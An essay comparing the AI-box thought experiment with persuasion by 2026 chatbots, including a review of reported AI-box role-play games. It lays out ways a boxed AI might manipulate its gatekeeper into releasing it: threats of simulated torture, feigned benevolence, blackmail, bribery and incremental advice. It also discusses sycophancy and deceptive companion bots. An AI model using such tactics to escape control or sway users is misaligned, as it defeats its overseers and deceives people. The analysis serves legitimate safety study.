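# The AI-box persuasion fear compared with persuasion by chatbots

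## What was the AI box, and how do people talk to AI systems today?

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, published a web page that begins with a conversation between two unnamed people. The first suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its original programmers, until its builders are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI would convince its guard to release it. The first objects that a person who doesn't want to release the AI can always keep saying no. The second answers that the AI would make that person want to let it out.

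Writers on AI risk use the term "AI box" for sealed hardware that isolates an AI from the world except for a narrow channel, usually text, to a human. It resembles an older tool in computer security, the sandbox, an isolated system in which engineers run programs they don't trust. A box with no channel would be safer but useless, because nobody could get an answer out of the AI or find out whether it was safe. Somebody therefore has to read what the AI writes, so the security of the box depends partly on that reader. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, applies the same worry to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, because showing people text already carries some risk.

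The reader is the gatekeeper, the person who talks to the boxed AI and has the power to release it. Yudkowsky's version has a single gatekeeper who knows the AI project well and has the right, as well as the physical ability, to open the box. (Yudkowsky grants that in a badly guarded building an AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but sets that case aside as a different question.)

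"Transhuman AI" is the older name for what most writers now call superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky's dialogue describes a mind that thinks "both faster and better than a human". The dispute depends on this definition because the second speaker's claim is only about minds of this kind. Neither speaker has ever met one, so the first speaker's inability to imagine the winning argument is weak evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky proposed testing this through role-play over text chat, with one person as the boxed AI and another as the gatekeeper, and called it the AI-box experiment.

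The dialogue leaves out how the AI would have learned to talk. The way today's AI systems learned to talk is public, at least in outline.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot starts as a language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text, most of it written by people. The developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over one stretch after another. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training pushes down the average of

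−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the actual next token and the terms after the bar are the tokens before it. The expression equals zero when the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The goal says nothing about conversation, or about influencing anyone.

A model fresh from this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as if it were filling out an exam paper. Post-training, the stage after text prediction, turns it into something people can use. In a common recipe, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those. Then human raters look at pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer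 a score r. They fit it so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B comes out as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if answer A scores two points higher, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like those that scored high.

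Companies vary this method widely, and much of the scoring now comes from other AI models or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. When companies use human ratings, those ratings show whether a person liked an answer on reading it. That usually depends partly on whether the answer was true or useful, but raters can also like an answer because it agrees with them.

Today's chatbots write fluently on almost any subject and reply within seconds at any hour. Many also remember earlier conversations, and many have a persona, a name and manner chosen by the developer or the user. OpenAI's "dots", launched in September 2026, combine most of these features. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as always-available assistants that people reach by text message or through workplace chat programs. Users name their dots and pick their shape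 (one of OpenAI's examples looks like a frog), and the dots learn their users' preferences and remember past conversations and decisions. In December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they find ways to help before the user asks.

A dot works through the apps its user has given it access to, and OpenAI built it to ask before taking a sensitive step such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software. An ordinary subscriber therefore makes small decisions, perhaps several times a week, about what an AI may access or do.

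People no longer communicate with AI systems only by text. About 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice mode, according to a company figure in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). That figure includes people who dictate their messages, so it overstates how many hold a spoken conversation with the chatbot.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, and over 100 million paying subscriptions, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Totals across companies are harder to find. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, using 2025 data, estimated that well over 1 billion people, and possibly around 1.5 billion, use standalone AI tools each month. ChatGPT's growth since then has made the lower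 figure out of date.

What people do with chatbots matters more here than how many open one. The most careful numbers come from the United States, where Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Of these adults, 49% use chatbots and 24% do so daily. The survey also asked about particular uses:

| Use | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
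|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

The 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship are a minority, but they number roughly ten million. Younger people rely on chatbots more, and one in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

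These shares vary a lot with the wording of the question. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives 27% as the share of American adult internet users with some significant emotional or social involvement with AI, several times the 4% who told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship. Counting only internet users explains part of the gap, but surely not most of it. Many people who wouldn't say they use a chatbot for companionship may still talk to it about personal matters such as a divorce. It seems safest to treat 4% as the share who would call their use companionship, and to leave open how many have some emotional tie.

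The advice figures deserve as much attention as the companionship ones, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a ballot measure invites its influence on that point, even without a bond with it. Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

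### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and attachment

People who worry about chatbots "manipulating" users often have quite different things in mind, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, and it can be legitimate. For example, a homeowner who plans to replace an old gas boiler with a new one might ask a chatbot about heat pumps, read an accurate comparison of running costs, and order a heat pump instead.

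Manipulation is influence that works by deception or by bypassing a person's judgment. Suppose a hotel's booking chatbot tells a customer that only one room is left, when there are thirty, and the customer pays at once. The false claim makes this manipulation, even if the customer would have booked after an honest answer.

Users can also influence the model, as happens with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a user shares a plan to open a restaurant, with no money set aside for the first slow months, and the chatbot calls it bold and well thought out. The user becomes more confident in the plan they already had, and doesn't hear about the missing money.

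Parasocial attachment is an emotional bond with a figure that does not return it as a person would, in this case a chatbot. For example, someone might say good night to the same chatbot every evening and feel bereft when an update changes its tone. They may still hold the same opinions they held a year ago, and the bond alone does not show whether they would be easier to influence.

The four terms name different kinds of things, which is one reason people confuse them. Persuasion is an effect, manipulation is a way of producing it, sycophancy is a tendency of the model, and attachment is a state of the user. A single conversation can involve all four, as when a companion chatbot flatters a lonely user who is attached to it and keeps them from cancelling a subscription by lying to them.

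### How researchers measure persuasion

Of the four, persuasion is the easiest to measure, and the basic experiment is simple. In a hypothetical example, researchers recruit 2,000 people and ask each how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should charge cars for entering the centre. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group talks for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the control group talks with a chatbot for the same time about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone answers the original question again.

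Say that both groups start at an average of 46. The first group ends at 55 and the control group at 48. The effect of the persuasion is then

55 − 48 = 7 percentage points,

and not the 9 points by which the first group moved. The control group shows that 2 of those points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time or because merely taking part in a study nudged them. Random assignment is what licenses the subtraction, since with enough people it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first answer. Someone who began at 90 will probably end high whatever happened in between, and taking that into account gives a more precise estimate.

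Effects on actions are calculated the same way. If 12% of the first group and 9% of the control group then sign a petition for the charge, the effect is 3 percentage points. A shift of 7 points on an attitude scale, however, doesn't mean that 7% of people changed sides.

An average also doesn't show how the change is spread. Seven points can mean that everybody moved by seven, or that one person in ten moved by seventy and the rest stayed where they were. The second pattern would matter far more for a worry about rare but drastic influence. As is usual in studies of this type, the participants know that they are in one, some of them guess what the researchers are hoping for, and payment often keeps them in a conversation they would otherwise have left. A second survey some weeks later can show whether an effect lasts, but not what a year of daily conversation would do.

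To compare a chatbot with human persuaders, researchers add a group that hears the case from a person. The result depends on who that person is. Superhuman persuasion means the ability to change minds or actions more than the best human persuaders can, so outdoing online volunteers on a 100-point scale doesn't show that a chatbot could outdo an experienced canvasser on a doorstep. Others can check a claim that a chatbot is more persuasive than humans only if researchers specify the humans, the measure and the setting.

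### Questions for the comparison

Laying the boxed AI of 2002 beside the chatbots of 2026 means asking the same things about both.

- Who is the target? It could be one guard who has resolved in advance to refuse, or anybody who opens an app, and people may come to the conversation wary or looking for help.
- Who wants the change? The AI might, or its developer, or a political campaign, or the user, or no one at all. Advertisers are candidates too: OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT's advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after the ads began.
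- By what means does the influence work? Good arguments, lies, agreement and affection are all possible, and they call for different defences.
- How often does it happen? A single conversation of two hours is one thing, and a short exchange every day for years is another, as is the same exchange with a hundred million people.
- What counts as success? In the dialogue of 2002 it is one decision by one person. For a chatbot it might be a few points on a scale, a purchase, a vote, or a user who comes back the next day.

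## Why did people believe a superintelligence could talk its way out?

The idea predates the 2002 dialogue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who thought people could safely use the results of superhuman machines confined by rules or physical barriers. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that, given some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". At that ratio, a master's ten-second pause gives the prisoner almost four months to plan the next message, and a two-hour conversation gives the prisoner about 228 years.

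Vinge had based his argument on how fast a confined AI could think, but Yudkowsky focused on the human guarding it: "Humans are not secure." The second speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue thinks a transhuman mind can probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), similarly wrote, in a line quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, that human beings "are not secure systems", least of all against a superintelligent "schemer and persuader". This became the standard view among people who worried about such machines. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, a box probably wouldn't hold a general AI in the long term, because the AI could persuade its human contact to free it.

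### The argument in seven premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces. Written out, it runs:

1. The AI wants to get out.
2. It can work out what its gatekeeper is like from very little data.
3. For nearly any person, some sequence of words would lead that person to open the box.
4. The AI can find that sequence.
5. Text carries enough information for the purpose.
6. The gatekeeper keeps listening for as long as it takes.
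7. Release is one act, and nobody can undo it.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are about the AI, namely what it wants, what it can infer and what it can find. Premises 3 and 6 are about humans, namely whether they have such a weak point and whether they go on listening. The capacity of the channel and the finality of release depend mostly on how engineers build the box. A more intelligent AI therefore doesn't make every premise more plausible. Intelligence can help an AI find a weakness in its guard, but it doesn't affect whether the guard had that weakness when the conversation started.

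### What the AI wants and what it can infer

Vinge's locked house makes the first premise, that the AI wants to get out, feel obvious, because any reader in that position would want to leave. An AI's motive needs a separate argument, usually that almost any long-range goal, from proving theorems to making money, becomes easier with more computers and wider access, so an AI with such a goal would value getting out as a means to it. This argument is weak for a system that answers questions and pursues nothing between them. Careful versions of the release argument therefore claim only that an AI will get out if it wants to and can talk to people.

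The case for inference from little data comes largely from a short story. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a human population with an average IQ of 140 that sees stars change brightness, one per second. Over a month and a half, the changes form a binary message of about 4.2 million bits. A second message arrives ten years later, followed by more. Scientists slowly work out that the messages are frames of a moving scene from a universe with different physics, and that its rather dim inhabitants are running our universe as a simulation. The humans guess at these creatures' psychology, plan how to persuade them "to let us out of the box", and pretend to be stupid so as not to alarm them. Once the two sides can talk, the escape takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans.

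The story puts the reader in the AI's place. Its moral is that even Einstein was far from using data efficiently. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple.

The story's author states a formal limit on how much an observer can infer. Each bit the observer receives can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so n bits narrow them by a factor of at most 2ⁿ. Thirty-three bits can single out one person among the 8 billion alive, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. English text holds very roughly one bit per letter, so a gatekeeper who types a few sentences reveals several times 33 bits.

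But bits of information help only if they are relevant to the question, and even the apple claim is disputed. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, investigated it in detail in 2023. Readers of the story have variously described the feat as anything from magical nonsense to barely superhuman.

Even if the apple claim is right, it doesn't carry over easily to people. Yudkowsky believes it because he thinks the physics of our universe is fairly simple, so a good reasoner could discover its laws early. But a gatekeeper has forty years of memories, a mood, and perhaps a sister with cancer, and no short equation yields these from the way the gatekeeper types. Skeptics add that brains may resemble the weather, in which small unknowns grow until prediction fails. They also compare people to computers that show the same picture but run different operating systems, so an attack that works on one will generally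 fail on another.

The AI might not need to know the individual well, though. General knowledge of human psychology could be enough, and an AI that had read human writing would have plenty of it. In academic philosophy, this idea led to a stricter version of the box, in which designers must keep the AI from escaping and also keep information about people from reaching it.

*That Alien Message* is much less useful for understanding persuasion itself. The humans succeed because Yudkowsky made the aliens dim, and the story covers their "oh-so-carefully" persuading the aliens in a single sentence that leaves out what they said.

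### Is there always something to say?

The first speaker in the 2002 dialogue couldn't think of a winning argument, but this is weak evidence that none exists. A chess beginner can't think of the grandmaster's winning plan either, and still loses. However, the record of earlier games gives the beginner good reason to expect defeat. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent persuaders, so the comparison doesn't show that a winning argument exists.

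The huge number of possible messages doesn't show that any of them would persuade someone to let the AI out. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, strings of 500 words, most of them gibberish. One of them might work, but it is also possible that none would.

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, thinks that there is no keyhole. Caplan is very confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because words don't have that sort of power. He has also bet against the wider fear. Caplan (2017) called Yudkowsky's worry about AI "fanciful" and paid Yudkowsky $100 on the spot, in exchange for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. (The bet is about the end of the world, so its outcome will say little about persuasion.)

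Caplan's example favors his side, because ten words are very few and suicide is about the last thing most people would agree to. A gatekeeper might read thousands of words, and opening the box could look like a good deed if the AI has just described the diseases it would cure. But Caplan is still right that the effect of words depends on what the listener already wants. A salesperson can sell a car to someone who is looking for one, but will usually fail with anyone else. Hypnotists also seem to need suggestible subjects, and even those subjects won't do just anything.

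Some people argue that if a person is physically able to do something, some brain state would produce that act, so a superintelligence would only need to find the right input. Experimenters have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they did it by putting light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shining light on the exposed tissue, whereas a boxed AI could only send text. A seizure is also a much cruder event than a decision. Attacks on AI models are a closer parallel. Attackers who know a model's internal numbers can construct harmless-looking inputs that force a particular output, but nobody has the equivalent numbers for a gatekeeper's brain.

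One candidate for the winning message is a threat, which LessWrong's wiki lists among the more speculative routes. The AI says that it will run millions of conscious copies of the gatekeeper, each starting in exactly this situation, and torture them for thousands of years. If there are N copies and one original, a gatekeeper who can't tell which one they are should put the chance of being the original at

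1 / (N + 1),

or about one in a million when N is a million. Refusing now looks dangerous. But the AI would have to know the gatekeeper's mind well enough to copy it, so the threat depends on the doubtful premise about inference from little data. And if a guard plainly ignores threats, the AI gains nothing by carrying one out. It seems unlikely that this would work on most people, although it might work on someone who takes such reasoning very seriously.

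### Finding the words and getting them across

Vinge's prisoner finds the right words by having more time to think. Vinge called a human-grade mind running at higher speed "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that speed could do everything. A dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years would presumably arrive at no human insight. Extra time is also a poor substitute for feedback, because a prisoner who plans for 228 years still learns about the guard only from what the guard types in two hours.

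Bostrom treated skill at influencing people as a separate capacity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategizing and social manipulation. Bostrom uses "social manipulation" to mean the skill to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. To count as a superpower, a skill must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, which here would include all the world's politicians, advertisers and con artists. Getting past one guard surely takes much less skill. An AI that lacked social skills might still build them if it was good at AI research.

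The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the inference that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but little control over what the mouse does.

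A more recent objection is that restricting communication could stop an AI from persuading people, however intelligent it is. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if half its pieces are removed, and an AI limited to 500 words might be in the same position. The analogy shows that limited means can cancel an advantage in intelligence, but not how severe the limits on a conversation would have to be. Scriptures and manifestos have moved people to extreme acts through words alone, even though they couldn't be tailored to each reader.

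Engineers could also make the channel much narrower. A commentary on Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes the extreme case, an AI that can answer typed questions only with yes or no. Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages, while a typed page of 2,000 letters holds around 2,000 bits. The human also picks the questions. According to the commentary, this restriction would make trickery harder. Still, a wrong "yes" can do damage if somebody acts on it, and few owners would be satisfied for long with an AI that can't explain its answers.

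The gatekeeper can also stop reading, and a program lacks the emotional hold that a mother has on her child. But the project needs someone to read the output, and the better the AI's answers are, the longer people will want to keep reading.

Builders have some control over whether release is a single irreversible act. They could require several people to agree, or widen the AI's access in stages and watch what it does after each. An AI that had copied itself onto other computers would be very hard to recall, which is a good reason to treat full release as final. However, Vinge's prisoner never asks for release. The masters follow one piece of helpful advice after another, so a guard who had resolved to refuse release would never face that decision. In this respect, Vinge's version of the argument, the oldest, is harder to answer than the later ones.

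### How persuasive would the AI have to be?

People who argue about "superpersuasion" often have different strengths of it in mind. A skeptic's scale from 2026 separates them:

| Level | What the persuader can do | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of well-supported points, but do worse than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson | People know they are talking to a program |
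| Ordinary human | Do as well as someone in the listener's own life who badly wants something | People often persuade by offering money, status or company, which a program lacks |
| Charismatic leader | Give people aims they would never have chosen, as the most persuasive figures in history did | Such leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to skill |
| Hypnotic | Tailor a great leader's appeal to huge numbers of people, or get someone to act out of character by means that look uncanny | Tailoring may add little, and hypnosis seems to need willing subjects |
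| Full behavioural control | Make a person do anything the body can do | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, or text too thin a channel to steer them |

The skeptic would be surprised by anything beyond the tailored mass appeal in the fourth row. Mass appeal needs a large audience, which a boxed AI doesn't have.

Yudkowsky's phrase about taking over a human mind suggests the levels of persuasiveness in the last two rows, but escape might require far less. An AI as persuasive as a charismatic leader could probably win over some guards, and one only as persuasive as an ordinary person could probably do so occasionally.

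### The strong claim and the weak claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The strong claim is that a superintelligence could persuade any gatekeeper to release it through text alone, while the weak claim is that it could sometimes persuade some gatekeepers to do so. Yudkowsky openly defended the first, which he called a "very strong claim".

Logical notation makes the difference clear. Let g be anyone who may sit at the terminal, and w any conversation the AI can produce.

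- Strong claim: for every g there is some w after which g opens the box.
- Weak claim: for at least one g there is some w after which g opens the box.
- Security of the box against persuasion: for every g and every w, g keeps the box shut.

The statement about security is true only if the weak claim is false, so anyone who relies on the box alone has to refute the weak claim. Refuting the strong claim isn't enough. Caplan may be right that no words would move him, and that would make him an excellent gatekeeper, but it wouldn't show that the colleague who takes the next shift could also resist.

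The weak claim also needs much less from the other premises. The AI doesn't need a detailed model of its guard, and there doesn't have to be a sequence of words that would persuade nearly everyone. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how an AI that only answers questions might get free. The methods that later work attributes to them are mostly familiar from human affairs: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery. They also considered answers that subtly change the world in the AI's favour. None of these methods requires such a sequence of words, and an AI might manage some of them without being superintelligent.

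Prisons may be weaker evidence against even the weak claim than they seem. They hold people of human-level intelligence with imperfect security, and inmates generally don't talk their way out. But inmates do sometimes win over a member of staff, who then brings in a phone or a tool. Societies can live with that because the police usually catch escaped prisoners. If nobody could recapture an escaped AI, a failure rate that is acceptable for a prison could be disastrous for the box, especially since small chances add up over repeated conversations.

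The security argument depends less on superhuman eloquence than its best-known versions suggest, and more on the AI trying to escape and its release being irreversible. A box whose guard gives way once in a thousand conversations is still a sensible extra precaution around an AI that is probably harmless, but it is a very poor one if it is the only thing stopping an AI that would kill people.

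## What did the AI-box experiments show?

Nathan Russell found it hard to imagine any words that would make him open the box. In March 2002 he talked with Yudkowsky, who was playing the AI, in a private chat channel, and let the AI out. David McFadzean took up the same challenge in July. He knew about Russell's game and pointed out that it didn't prove anything, but he also let the AI out. Russell would have earned $10 for keeping the AI in the box, and McFadzean $20.

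Yudkowsky listed the two games in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message he sent to a mailing list on 6 July, and linked to a set of suggested rules. The rules came after the games, in which the players had agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky says he still followed the rules' restrictions on the AI player.

### The rules

These rules matter most for judging the results:

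- The game lasts at least two hours. The AI player can't lose before then, and can still win afterwards if the gatekeeper stays to talk.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole power over the box and may not consult friends. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can argue badly, drop out of character or simply refuse.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise anything within the story, but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world beyond the agreed stake.
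- Only a deliberate release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't.
- The AI player decides how any test turns out. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one, and a gatekeeper who wants a week to think hears that the week has passed.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree to.

The game starts from the premise that the AI wants to get out and that its guard keeps listening, so it mostly tests whether conversation can persuade someone who has resolved to refuse.

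Some of the rules make it harder for the AI player to win than it would be for a real AI to escape. One gatekeeper won by never opening the box, but over two hours and twenty minutes made concessions that would have left a real AI with little need to ask for more: access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and permission to have nanobots released into the atmosphere.

Other rules help the AI player, because a real guard could sleep on the decision or talk to a colleague. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a gaming forum thread, Byzantine Laser suspected that the AI would win much less often against three researchers than against one. A prison guard who wants to help an inmate escape still has to get the inmate past other guards, and knowing this makes the guard less likely to try. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, but had no time to run them.

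### The reported games

Almost everything public about these games comes from the players' own posts. The critical wiki article *AI-box experiment* covers three later games in which Yudkowsky's opponents bet up to $5,000 against him. In September 2013, the pseudonymous player Tuxedage reported a win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and further games followed. The player pinkgothic (2015) describes winning as the AI in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, and datawitch (2024) describes losing to the AI player in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

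| AI player | Gatekeeper | When | Money at stake | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 for holding out | AI |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 for holding out | AI |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | After July 2002 | Up to $5,000 for giving in | AI |
| Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | After July 2002 | Up to $5,000 for giving in | Gatekeeper |
| Yudkowsky | D. Alex | After July 2002 | Up to $5,000 for giving in | Gatekeeper |
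| Justin Corwin | 26 trials | Not stated | Not stated | AI in many, not all |
| Tuxedage | Unnamed | January 2013 | Not stated | Gatekeeper |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | By September 2013 | Not stated | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | By September 2013 | Not stated | AI |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Gatekeeper |
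| Tuxedage | Anonymous | By December 2013 | Not stated | AI |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2015 | None | AI |
| Ra | datawitch | 2024 | None | AI |

Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses in total, which seems to include the win as gatekeeper. That leaves two wins and three losses playing the AI.

Corwin's trials would be the most useful, because there were many of them and Corwin approached the subjects instead of waiting for people who wanted to play. They also had no time limit, but LessWrong's wiki gives no exact count of wins. A reader of Tuxedage's post remembered what were probably the same trials, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible", so it is weak evidence. By this account, everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point because she thought AI itself was immoral.

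Excluding Corwin, the AI player won seven of the thirteen games in the table. That share surely overstates how often the AI player wins, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. One of datawitch's readers, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many others had never reported a win they thought predictable. Another reader had beaten a friend "with ease" around 2015. Some gatekeeper wins are written up, including *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, in which the AI player relied on the prospect of revolting text and lost. But Tuxedage, who had good reason to make AI wins look normal, called them the exception among the many games people had played.

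Hearsay also distorts the record. One of pinkgothic's readers believed that the AI had won another published game, but the person who had played the AI replied that it hadn't. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Yudkowsky as "often able to convince the gatekeepers" using only persuasive arguments. "Often" is generous for three wins in five games, and outside readers can't know how he won because the transcripts are secret.

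### How the AI players won

Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and did it "the hard way". Tuxedage, another player, has described preparing scripts, studying opponents in advance and relying on emotion more than logic. Tuxedage believes there are difficult triggers that differ from person to person, but no easy one that works on everyone. The AI in pinkgothic's game appealed to the gatekeeper's compassion.

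If triggers are personal, knowing the person helps. Ra and datawitch live together, and pinkgothic had role-played with Tarwedge for years, so neither game is much evidence about an AI that must learn what its guard is like from a few lines of typing. Knowing someone slightly may not be enough. Tuxedage had met Alexei before and expected this to be an advantage, but misjudged Alexei's personality and lost.

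The rules also varied. Tuxedage's rules forbid gatekeepers from answering every message with just "k" or browsing other websites during the game, and pinkgothic used the same rules. Against Alexei, Tuxedage gave up the AI player's power to decide the facts of the story, so Alexei could answer an argument about people dying every day by declaring that nobody dies in the story's world. Alexei won, but thought Tuxedage would have won under the usual rules.

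SoundLogic's case illustrates the danger of a single irreversible release. When a reader asked whether letting the AI out still seemed right, SoundLogic thought it over and said no. The earlier belief that release was right had been more like a phase that lasted quite a while than a momentary lapse. Unlike a persuader who needs a vote next month, a boxed AI needs its guard to stay persuaded only long enough to type a sentence.

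### Should the transcripts be public?

Yudkowsky's main reason for secrecy is that readers of a transcript would say that they wouldn't have fallen for that, and would go on feeling safe. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". (A root password gives complete control of a computer.)

Privacy also changes what happens in the game. datawitch said things to Ra that they wouldn't want on a public forum, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the promise of secrecy. A gatekeeper who expects publication may also hold out to avoid being known as the person who gave in.

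Because the conversations are secret, no one can check whether a win has anything to do with a real AI. A popular theory is that Yudkowsky stepped out of the role-play and argued that people would take the dangers of AI seriously if they heard he had been let out. One commenter in *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, a discussion of such theories, replies that this would break the rule against real-world considerations. Yudkowsky denies violating the spirit of the game. The critique *about the ai box experiment* goes further, arguing that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out.

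That is correct as a description of the evidence from the secret games. Fraud still seems unlikely, because someone faking the results would have had no reason to include two expensive losses. It is harder to rule out that a gatekeeper sincerely gave in to an argument that works only in a game.

As a compromise, one of datawitch's readers proposed that someone both players trust read the logs and answer a few questions about them, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe. Tuxedage's games had already come close to this. Alexei read the logs of Tuxedage's game against the anonymous gatekeeper in September 2013 and confirmed that nobody broke the rules, and another reader did the same for the win against SoundLogic. These checks make it hard to believe that the players invented the games, but other people still can't judge from them whether the winning argument was any good.

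pinkgothic published the logs of the 2015 game, after wrongly assuming that Yudkowsky would object. They have flaws. The gatekeeper's computer restarted during the session, and the players reconstructed the missing part from memory. A colleague who reviewed the game thought the agreed backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, might have made the gatekeeper too trusting, though she still counted it as a win. The timing is odd as well. At the start pinkgothic set a deadline of two and a half hours, after which the AI would lose. The gatekeeper gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, having forgotten to look at the clock.

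Readers reacted partly as Yudkowsky had predicted. One wrote that, if they were worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never do what this gatekeeper did. The same reader still found the account very convincing evidence that somebody would, even for an AI that wasn't superintelligent. Another still didn't believe the result but accepted that it seemed real. In this small sample, publishing the logs persuaded doubters better than secrecy had, at least of the weak claim that some gatekeepers would give in.

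### Did money make the difference?

Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes games, and many readers concluded that his methods fail when the gatekeeper has a real reason to refuse. Carl Shulman, who lost the first high-stakes game, largely agrees. He had intended to be indifferent to the stakes and wanted to see the methods. He later wrote that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that the win had made Yudkowsky overconfident.

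Five games are weak evidence about whether the stakes mattered. If the three wins had fallen at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would be among them 3 times in 10. If Shulman is counted as a player who didn't care about the money, all three games with such players were wins and the other two were losses. Chance would produce that split 1 time in 10, which is more suggestive, but this comparison relies on regrouping the games after seeing the results.

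Yudkowsky's policy had been to play only people who wanted to rely on a box and couldn't imagine being persuaded, but the later challengers offered thousands of dollars, and he thought most of them were simply curious. The wiki article claims that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders, but elsewhere it describes his gatekeepers as random people who challenged him. Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who won, evidently did listen to him. In a comment quoted in the article, Wallace says he seriously considered throughout whether to release the AI but never came close to doing so.

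It is also unclear which stakes are realistic. The guard of a real AI would have far more to lose than $5,000, which should make refusal easier, but would also have more to gain if the AI might be friendly and able to cure diseases. A bet adds only to the reasons for refusing. A player may decide that release would be best for the world in the story, but still not want to lose the money. One reader in the same discussion therefore argued that a game without a bet is the most realistic, provided the gatekeeper can really imagine guarding a real AI.

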